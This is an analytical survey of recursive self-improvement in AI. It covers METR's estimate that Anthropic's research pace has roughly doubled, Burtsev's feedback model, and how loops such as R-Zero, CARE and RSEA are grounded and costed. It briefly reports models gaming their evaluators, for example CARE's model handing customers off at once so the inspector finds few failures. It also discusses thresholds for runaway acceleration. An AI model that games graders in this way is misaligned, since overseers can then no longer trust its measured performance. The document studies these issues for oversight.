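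The main question about a loop of this size is how much the laboratory's existing models speed up its work on improving them. Most of the relevant data are inside the company. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders know about such work only from what the laboratories publish, so there is least evidence about the most advanced systems. Some measures are now public, and in 2026 an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

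### Counting code

The simplest measure is the share of code that Claude writes. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a figure of over 80 per cent for code merged into Anthropic's software in May 2026. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. But this share doesn't measure whether the company gets more done, because Claude could write nearly all the code without the company producing more than before.

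In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The October filing puts the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, far more than any estimate of the company's research progress.

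In a July note for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, Thomas Kwa examines the eightfold figure (METR, 2026). Kwa considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double output. For researchers to produce eight times the code, AI must also have sped up the other work, or much of the new code must need less of it.

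Kwa suggests several reasons why the extra code may be worth less. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It may also have made researchers more than twenty times faster at writing low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5 to 20 per cent as valuable as normal code. Researchers may even write useless code because they enjoy it. Kwa still found it plausible that AI had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, though others at METR disagreed.

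### Who leads the research?

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it has the weaknesses of any learned judge.

The figure doesn't show how much faster the research went. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because work that Claude leads still takes time.

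*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. Chen, Wang and Qu's summary of Anthropic's essay gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because it describes AI as far advanced in carrying out research but still limited in choosing which problems matter.

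There is some evidence that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research project, a much narrower task than choosing the project. Anthropic tested the model at difficult decision points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

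On OpenAI's "RSI Index", GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent. The index scores individual models, so it can at most indicate what a model could contribute to research. How much OpenAI gains from a model also depends on whether staff have time to check its ideas and enough chips to test them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the output of the whole laboratory. From August to October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results.

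The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
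| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. A jump can look like acceleration. If a score normally rises by ten points a year and one model adds an extra ten, that year's gain doubles to twenty, but the next year's may be ten again.

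METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far it applies to less tidy work. AP (2026) described the result more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, so the strongest models' scores are less certain.

A steeper capability trend doesn't show what caused the acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, points out that the slope reflects the work that went into a model, not the model's own contribution to later ones. At that time, Anthropic attributed the upward bend to advances by human researchers. METR now guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute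 was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about its cause.

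METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

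Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

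The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's securities filing says only that the company "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Published estimates range from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to establish whether Anthropic is above or below two.

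### When gains amplify themselves

A doubled pace may be a one-off gain, or it may lead to further acceleration. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds. In August 2026, Burtsev proposed a model that gives a condition for such compounding.

In the model, x is the research capability of a laboratory's AI, measured by how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of tasks. The pace at which x rises is

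dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here r is the baseline productivity from people, money and computers. The factor f(x) shrinks as the easier improvements run out. The last factor is the boost from AI. Φ depends on the laboratory's capability at a time τ earlier, because a new ability helps research only once it reaches a model that researchers use.

Suppose that capability rises by 0.01. Three quantities determine what happens to the pace of research:

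- **Recursive gain, a**, is how strongly greater capability could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. If a = 3, productivity could rise by about 3 per cent.
- **Operational closure, χ**, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the successor. If χ = 0.5, the actual rise is about 1.5 per cent.
- **Frontier hardness, σ**, is the rate at which research gets harder as capability advances. If σ = 2, productivity falls by about 2 per cent.

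In this example the loss outweighs the gain. Burtsev compares them in a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Suppose one of two identical laboratories makes a small extra improvement by luck. If R is above 1, its lead in capability grows over later rounds of development. If R is below 1, the lead shrinks, although both laboratories keep making progress.

Burtsev sets x to 0 for present capability and to 1 for the limit of the current research paradigm. In the main scenarios, σ = 2/(1 − x), so research becomes harder as capability approaches the limit. The table shows R for a = 3 and two fixed values of χ.

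| Capability x | Hardness σ | R if χ = 0.5 | R if χ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

At x = 0, both laboratories could have the same AI model. The second one amplifies its gains because it wastes fewer of them, but only until x reaches about 0.17, where the growing difficulty of research brings R back to 1. A scientific breakthrough that raised the limit could start another period of amplification.

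### Fast progress with R below 1

In the model, doubling a laboratory's baseline productivity r makes its AI models improve faster but leaves R unchanged, because it doubles both the effect of feedback and the rate at which the laboratory uses up the easy improvements. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that R exceeds 1.

AI feedback can also save a lot of time without amplifying itself. In Burtsev's scenarios, χ starts at 0.5 and rises with capability. Burtsev arbitrarily places human-level general intelligence at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, and chose the baseline so that the first milestone would come in 2050 without any feedback.

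| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a = 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but the second milestone arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. These dates aren't forecasts, because nobody has directly measured the value of a, and how χ and σ change with capability is also assumed.

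A laboratory can also pass R = 1 without anyone noticing, because the resulting growth can be too slow to distinguish from ordinary variation in research progress. At the baseline pace of these scenarios, with R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a small lead would grow by about 1.6 per cent a year and take 44 years to double.

### Why delay limits the speed

More researchers and chips make an amplifying loop faster, but only up to a point, because every improvement still has to wait for the next model. For a given R above 1, the growth rate of a small lead therefore has an upper limit:

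maximum growth rate = ln R / τ

With R = 1.2 and τ = 0.5 years, the limit is about 0.36 a year. The lead therefore grows by at most 44 per cent annually, since two cycles multiply it by at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If the laboratory shortened the cycle to three months, it could complete four cycles a year and the lead could slightly more than double. Burtsev notes that other limits may apply sooner, such as how much research can usefully be done in parallel.

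### More than one laboratory

A boundary drawn around a single company may be too small to contain the whole loop. Researchers change jobs, read one another's papers and use the same software, so an improvement at one company can raise productivity at others. Suppose that in each cycle, every improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 of a further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.3 at the other. Each laboratory alone would have an R of 0.8, too low to amplify its gains, but the two together have an R of 1.1.

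Burtsev compares an open group of laboratories with a group of closed ones. The open group puts 20 per cent less effort into research but reaches the second milestone 2.8 years after the first, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. These results also depend on invented values, but they help explain the difficulty with METR's redactions. If Anthropic is right that the evidence could accelerate its competitors, publishing it would help outsiders judge one loop but might strengthen the larger one.

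### Are chips or researchers the bottleneck?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because they are only one input. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Capability comes from training compute as well as from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
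2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, at perhaps 10 times.

Cotra observes that this agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

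Kwa's guess was much lower, with overall progress doubling when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. Different views about how much weight to give experiments could produce a gap this large. Suppose methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiments have equal weights, as in Cotra's second step, this takes 6.3 times the labour. It takes 3.7 times the labour if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 21 times if the weight is 0.3.

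These calculations assume that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up by adding AI researchers. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage of chips eventually stops the gains. The table shows the effect on research output when compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

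| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the output | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour are substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. Because of that growth, a laboratory with ten times as many chips may not be able to run any more full-sized experiments than before.

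The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If methods that work in small models usually work in large ones, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute. But if important problems appear only at full size, even brilliant researchers have to wait for enough chips to run large experiments.

METR's assessment supports the more optimistic view, since Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a doubling so far doesn't rule out that the inputs are complements. In the last row of the table, output can nearly double before it stalls, and with a weight of 0.7 for labour the ceiling would be 3.3 times the starting output.

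Compute can enter Burtsev's model in several ways. Extra chips may simply raise r, and a shortage may prevent a laboratory from running a model it already knows how to build. Neither changes R. But if good ideas go unused for lack of chips to test them, more compute raises χ, and R rises with it. Faster training runs can shorten τ. AlphaEvolve's savings would have the same effects as a small purchase of chips.

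### What the published figures could pin down

Each of the published measures relates to some part of the model, but none isolates a single term.

| Measure | Closest term | What else one would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code | χ | How much of the code contributed to a better model |
| Share of research led by Claude | χ | Whether the research went faster and its results reached the successor |
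| OpenAI's RSI Index | a | How much a higher score raises a laboratory's productivity |
| METR's estimate of pace | The overall pace, dx/dt | How much harder the research became over the same period |

METR's two main figures together come closest to measuring the feedback. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI's added help would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

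This rough figure reflects both a and χ, so a very helpful model at an inefficient company could produce the same figure as a less helpful one at an efficient company. It also doesn't determine R, because σ is missing. The doubling of pace would imply an average R of about 1.6 if harder problems alone would have cut productivity by 26 per cent over the period, but about 0.8 if they would have cut it by 45 per cent.

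The delay τ should be the easiest term to measure, since a company knows when its staff began to use each model and when the successor was ready. Sunehag's replacement test, which swaps the current model for an older one, could estimate the product of χ and a if the laboratory followed the results through to the next training run. To measure σ, a team would have to try to improve both an older and a newer system with the same tools and resources. Comparing the results would show how much harder the work has become.

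Anthropic may already have some of this information, because the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress are probably relevant to σ, and the details about bottlenecks are probably relevant to χ. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

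## The loops compared by closure, grounding and cost

The broad definition of recursive self-improvement covers both Anthropic's laboratory, which depends on people at every stage, and R-Zero, which writes, answers and marks its own mathematics problems with nobody involved. The table compares the six kinds of loop. "Recursive gain" means, following Sunehag, that a successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

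| Loop | What changes | What stays fixed | Where people come in | Source of grounding | Cost of a step | Test of recursive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Absolute Zero, R-Zero) | Weights | Training method and reward rules | They audit outcomes | A Python interpreter in Absolute Zero, nothing in R-Zero | 80,000 answers a round in R-Zero, for labelling alone | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Weights, tests, rules of the archive | They audit outcomes | Programming tests | $275 per child, about $540 per child kept | Partial: a run with a fixed editor did worse, on a smaller budget |
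| AIDE² | Scaffold of a research agent | Both models, tasks, grading | They audit outcomes | Private scores from running programs | 14 proposals and 27 hours per accepted rewrite | One exchange of improvers, inconclusive |
| Agents that train a model (Amazon) | Adapter weights and a search policy | Base model, evaluation code, constitution | They audit outcomes | NVIDIA's hidden puzzles | Eight workers a round, several weeks for four rounds | None |
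| AlphaEvolve | Infrastructure | Evaluation function, and Gemini's weights during a search | They choose targets and approve deployment | Measured speed, simulations, correctness checks | Up to about 100 hours of computing per program, then months until the next Gemini | None |
| Laboratory (Anthropic) | Models, tools and methods | No single part | They direct, supervise and review | Experiments, benchmarks, outside assessors | Unpublished | None published |

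The last column is nearly empty because researchers have compared improvers only in the two loops that edit scaffolds. The reason is probably cost. A scaffold is text, so experimenters can copy it and start two improvers from the same point. The laboratory loop, which has the largest consequences, is the hardest to test this way because it would require building two successors to a frontier model.

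*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It describes MetaRSI, which improves a language model's training data, scaffold and weights in turn. Starting from a version that MetaRSI had already improved once, the paper compared a second round of improvement by the original improver with one by a rewritten improver, on equal budgets. The average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.9 points with the original and by 7.2 with the rewritten one. If the improver counts as part of the system, this is recursive gain in a single round, because the revised system made a larger improvement with the same resources. But later periods gained less on the same budget, and the fifth added only 1.4 points, even though MetaRSI kept revising its improver. Apparently, the remaining improvements got harder faster than the improver got better.

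### How the boundary changes the verdict

Chen, Wang and Qu's three-degree scale puts every loop in the table except the laboratory in the middle group, where an automatic signal picks the changes and people audit the outcomes. The scale therefore does little to distinguish these loops. Where the analyst draws the system's boundary makes more difference, as the Darwin Gödel Machine shows.

| Boundary drawn around | Does the system improve itself? | What comes from outside |
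|---|---|---|
| The language model | No, its weights are the same at the end | The scaffold, the tasks and the tests |
| The agent (model and scaffold) | Yes, it went from solving 20 per cent of the tasks to 50 | The tests, the rule for choosing parents, and the model that diagnoses failures |
| The research team and its computers | Unknown, since nobody measured whether the team now builds agents faster | Models from two AI companies and public bug reports |

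The answers differ because what counts as the system's own work depends on the boundary. In Sunehag's example, a scaffold writes a prompt for its model. If the boundary encloses only the model, the prompt is outside information and the work of writing it isn't counted. If it encloses the whole workflow, the system produced the prompt itself, so the computation used to write it is part of the total.

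Widening the boundary can also change the verdict on whether a loop is closed from no to yes. Finding a faster kernel doesn't improve AlphaEvolve as an agent, but it lets Google as a company train its next Gemini a little sooner, and that Gemini can power a later AlphaEvolve. The verdict on Amazon's agents also changes to yes, because the puzzle-solving model never did any research but the search policy shaped every later round.

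Grounding also depends on where the boundary is drawn. A benchmark written by a company's own staff is outside the model but inside the company, so it can help correct the model's mistakes but still miss problems that the company's staff overlook. METR's assessors came from outside both the model and the company.

None of these boundaries is correct in every case, but a developer making a claim about a loop should state which one they are using and apply it throughout. Otherwise they could use a narrow boundary to report that the loop runs without people and a wide one to report how much it gained.

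### Checkable fields or capable models?

Most of the loops in the table work on programs or mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Researchers may have chosen these subjects because checking is cheap, or because language models are good at them. Tan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by counting where improvement loops exist. They found 55 loops across 22 fields, and placed each field on a five-step ladder according to how people verify its practical work:

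1. running tests or matching an exact answer
2. simulation
3. reproducing a published result
4. carrying out a procedure with an instrument
5. expert judgement with no agreed answer

Of the 55 loops, 53 are in fields on the first three steps. The other two are one in robotic manipulation and one in law that only sorts cases by criminal charge. Robotic manipulation has a closed loop even though models score 12.8 per cent on a test of it, while economics has none despite a score of 80.8 per cent. The count more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 additional loops was on the fourth or fifth step.

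Across the 17 fields with a capability score, the number of loops correlates with both capability and position on the ladder. With capability held constant, the correlation with the ladder is −0.67, meaning that fields where checking is harder have fewer loops. With ladder position held constant, the correlation with capability is 0.45 and not statistically significant. Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, not capability, determines the frontier.

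The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With only 17 fields, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77, so capability may matter a good deal. The capability scores are also hard to compare across fields. Those for history, philosophy and economics come from GPT-4o, an old model, answering multiple-choice questions, while several of those for programming come from much newer models doing practical tasks. A newer model would presumably score higher in the humanities, but a practical test would lower its score. On six pairs of tests, scores for practical work were 35 to 83 points below scores for recall.

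The rules for inclusion also favour fields where results are easy to check. The count includes only systems with a reported numerical result on a named benchmark, and such benchmarks are most common in those fields. Most people who build these systems are also programmers, and they may start with the subject they know.

A field's place on the ladder does not show how a particular loop checks its answers. Mathematics is on the first step, but R-Zero took its answers from a majority vote. MOSS, a programming system included in the count, relies on a grader's rubric instead of tests. Easy verification makes a well-grounded loop possible, but the designers still have to use it.

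### Another company's model as evidence

When no check is easy to run, a loop can get feedback from a different model. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this on a small scale, using OpenAI's o1 to diagnose the failures of agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) built a whole training loop around this arrangement. Its model has 31 billion weights and answers customers of a food-delivery service in seven regions.

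An outside frontier model reads the conversations, looks for failures, and works out whether the in-house model, a faulty tool or a faulty instruction caused each one. If the in-house model caused the failure, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a repair. A frozen copy of the in-house model then reads the diagnosis and the repair, and the model in training, which sees neither, learns to make the decisions the copy would make. A new version replaces the old one only if its combined test score is at least as high, a comparison with real customers confirms it, and a person approves.

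After five rounds, the share of test conversations in which the in-house model had a confirmed failure had fallen from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent, compared with 4.60 per cent for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. The share of simulated cases that the in-house model handled correctly improved much less, from 93.0 to 94.1 per cent, and had been higher after an earlier round.

These two measures rest on different evidence. In the simulation, a refund counts only if the simulated ordering system has carried it out, whatever the model tells the customer. The failure rate is measured by the same inspection procedure that supplied the training failures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng require an audit to use tasks that the loop has not used and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the loop. CARE keeps its test cases out of training, but they help decide which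 version to promote, and the developers also used them to choose among four training settings for the final version. The test therefore fails the requirement on tasks, and its grader may not be independent. Part of the fall in the failure rate could come from selecting versions that happened to do well on these cases, or from the model learning what the inspector objects to.

In one failed experiment, the simulated orders exposed a problem that the inspector largely missed. With another training method, the model learned to hand customers to a human immediately. It handled only 15.1 per cent of the simulated cases correctly. Yet the inspector found failures in just 1.88 per cent of the conversations, a lower rate than for the version the company deployed, because conversations that end immediately contain few mistakes.

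Customer satisfaction is a third kind of evidence. It started 4.6 percentage points lower for the in-house model than for GPT-5.4 and ended 1.7 points higher. The final difference could be due to chance, and the whole six-point change is only borderline significant, based on a rough calculation from the reported p-values. But the difference moved in the in-house model's favour in each of the last four rounds, so some real improvement is likely.

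Another company's model therefore counts as outside evidence to the extent that its mistakes differ from the in-house model's. Suppose the in-house model goes wrong in 100 of 1,000 conversations. If the outside model misses one mistake in ten at random, 10 go undetected. If it also shares the misconceptions behind half of the mistakes, it misses those 50 and 5 of the others. It then reports a failure rate of 4.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, and further training removes only the mistakes it detects. Some overlap is likely, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Human reviewers could measure the overlap by checking a random sample of the conversations that the outside model passed. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how the failure rate compares with human judgements in the various languages.

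The outside model also adds knowledge to the loop because it writes the repairs. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe CARE as self-improving in its weights and training experience but not as autonomous. In MetaRSI, by contrast, the model being improved filled every role that needed a model, and only the tests and answer keys came from outside. An experiment in which CARE's own model wrote the repairs, with inspection and verification unchanged, could show how much CARE's improvement depends on the outside model.

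### How little grounding is enough?

Even if a check is fully independent, it is unclear how often a loop needs it. Zenil and colleagues showed with their mixing formula that outside data can remove all of a model's initial error even as its share shrinks towards zero, so no fixed percentage can be the general answer. But the formula describes imitation of a fixed distribution. In most loops, the tasks change as the model improves, and harder tasks bring new mistakes. The minimum amount of checking would then depend on how fast the loop produces errors and how many a check can catch.

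Most experiments have turned grounding fully on or fully off. Pu and colleagues tested intermediate levels by weakening their filter in steps until their loop collapsed, but they located the collapse point for only one set-up and one kind of task. Different kinds of grounding are also hard to add up, since nobody knows how many customer ratings are worth one verified proof.

A better experiment would use a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the interpreter can determine the right answer to every task. The experimenters would then know the right answers even where they withheld them from the loop. The interpreter would check a random share of the new tasks, throwing out the invalid ones and supplying the correct answers to the rest. For unchecked tasks, the loop would use a majority vote, as R-Zero does. The share checked would vary between runs (100, 30, 10, 3, 1 or 0 per cent), while the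 model, number of tasks and amount of computation stayed the same. With 8,000 tasks a round, 1 per cent would be 80 checks.

Each run should last at least 15 rounds, because a loop can perform well for several rounds before it declines. With five runs at each of the six levels, the experiment would take 450 rounds and, at R-Zero's rate, 36 million answers for labelling. The experimenters would measure accuracy on unseen tasks, the share of correct training answers and the variety of the tasks. The minimum amount of checking for this loop would lie between the lowest level at which accuracy does not decline by the last round and the next level down. If accuracy changed smoothly with the number of checks, there would be no minimum, and the experiment would only show how many more checks each further point of accuracy requires.

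Two additions would make the result more useful:

- **Timing.** One group of runs would receive all its checks early, another would spread the same number evenly, and another would receive them all late. The mixing formula predicts the same result for early and late checks, since it multiplies the same factors in a different order, and more remaining error for an even spread. In a real loop early mistakes shape later tasks, so early checks might be worth more than late ones.
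- **Another company's model.** In some runs, it would replace the interpreter. If 10 per cent of its verdicts worked as well as 3 per cent of the interpreter's, one interpreter check would be worth about three of its opinions on those tasks.

The answer would still apply to only one model and one kind of task. Repeating the experiment with a larger model and harder tasks would show whether the minimum changes.

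### Comparing what a step costs

The costs in the first table are in dollars, hours, answers and workers, so they do not show which loop is cheapest. Tan and colleagues budget for four resources that they treat as impossible to exchange for one another: tokens, calendar time, chip time and queries to the verifier. Their list leaves out human hours, although people can fill several of the roles in their system. A fair comparison of two loops could go as follows:

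1. Choose one starting system, one system boundary and one set of tasks.
2. Give each loop the same budget, and give it also to a plain search with the original system.
3. Count every attempt, including those that crashed or lost.
4. List computation, human hours, outside evaluations and calendar time separately.
5. Measure the gain on tasks that neither loop has used to choose anything.
6. Run each loop several times, and divide the total cost by the gain.

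Step 3 can reverse a ranking. Suppose loop A edits a prompt and loop B retrains a small model, and each accepted change gains one point on unseen tasks.

| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of one attempt | $50 | $200 |
| Attempts per accepted change | 20 | 4 |
| Computing cost per accepted change | $1,000 | $800 |
| Expert time per accepted change | None | 1 hour |

Loop B is cheaper than loop A when failed attempts are included, although A looks four times cheaper if only the successful attempt is counted. B also requires an hour of an expert's time, so A is cheaper for anyone who has to pay the expert more than $200. If a report converted that hour into dollars at a single rate, readers who pay experts a different rate could not recalculate the total.

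Accepted changes that bring no improvement further raise the cost of each real improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which the share of false promotions reached 20.7 per cent under existing evaluation methods. If that share of loop B's accepted changes did nothing, each real improvement would cost about $1,009 in computing. Measuring the gain on unseen tasks automatically accounts for such ineffective changes.

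Some costs arise only after the loop has finished. If an addition to a scaffold costs $100 to find and adds one cent to the cost of every later task, while training costs $10,000 and adds nothing, the scaffold is cheaper for the first 990,000 tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that fully replacing GPT-5.4 with an in-house model cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5 per cent, but that figure leaves out the research and additional staff the in-house model requires.

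### Rankings under a common test

Developers usually report each method on a benchmark where it helps. But *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tests a basic agent and several ways of improving it on the same benchmarks. The language model stays frozen throughout, and most of the methods improve a text that goes into its prompt. On each benchmark, every method uses the same model and the same number of trial runs.

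The paper's own method, RSEA, rewrites its advice after each batch of trials. It replaces its best version only if the new one scores strictly higher on tasks set aside for this comparison. The table shows four of the seven methods.

| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Retail service (τ-bench) | Online shopping (WebShop, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent (ReAct) | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
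| Workflows taken from past successes (AWM) | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| Notes rewritten during the work (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| RSEA | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

Testing only on household tasks would have favored the Dynamic Cheatsheet, but on shopping it scored two thirds lower than the basic agent. RSEA avoided that drop because every new version did worse on the held-out tasks, so it kept none of them and ran as the basic agent. The small difference between RSEA and the basic agent in the table is noise.

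The change in ranking may be partly due to the difference in models, because the household tasks used one with 7 billion weights and the other tasks used one with 30 billion. The workflow method's lead in retail service is 6 tasks out of 60, which could be due to chance. The methods also used different total amounts of compute despite equal numbers of trial runs, because they differ in how often they call the model to rewrite their text.

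The basic agent did better than any of the evolved texts when it could retry failed household tasks with notes on what had gone wrong, solving 76.4 per cent. Adding RSEA's advice raised this to 79.4 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. Retries use extra attempts on every new task, so a fair comparison must fix the budget for using an agent as well as the budget for improving it.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the tasks set aside for selection. The resulting agent scored 100 per cent on the tasks that had guided the search and 66.7 per cent on new ones, while RSEA with its usual rule scored 67.3 per cent on new ones. The rule made little difference to the score on new tasks in this case, but without it, a developer who looked only at the search score would have thought the agent was perfect.

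### One score or a profile?

A single score for how closed a loop is can mislead, because a loop may be closed in one of the three senses and not in another. R-Zero would score near the top both for running without people and for relying on its own evidence, but by its fourth round it was getting worse. Anthropic's laboratory would score low on both, yet METR estimates that the laboratory's pace has doubled. A single score would make it easier to set a regulatory threshold or chart the field's progress, but a regulator who ranked loops by it would wrongly worry more about R-Zero than about Anthropic's laboratory.

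Reliance on a model's own evidence makes lasting improvement less likely, whereas a high value of Burtsev's operational closure, the fraction of a possible gain that reaches the successor, makes it more likely. Adding the two into one score hides both effects, and changing their weights in the score would not solve this. The level scales for self-improvement avoid the problem only when each scale measures a single thing.

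A short profile keeps the entries separate. Wu and colleagues similarly compare studies on four criteria: independent testing, control of resources, transfer to other tasks and evaluation over several rounds. A profile of CARE might look like this.

| Entry | CARE |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The in-house model and its training, without the outside model |
| Role of people | They repair faulty tools and instructions, and approve each release |
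| Outside evidence | Simulated orders, customer ratings, another company's model |
| Errors shared with that model | Unknown |
| Path back into the loop | Each version's failures provide training material for the next |
| Cost of the last step | 280 repairs and 559 test cases; human hours unreported |
| Recursive gain | Untested |

A profile is harder to use than a single number, and a developer could still advertise only its most flattering entry. A fixed list of entries, marked "unknown" or "untested" where applicable, makes such selective reporting harder. Regulators can also set a threshold on a single entry, such as whether a loop may change its own evaluator.

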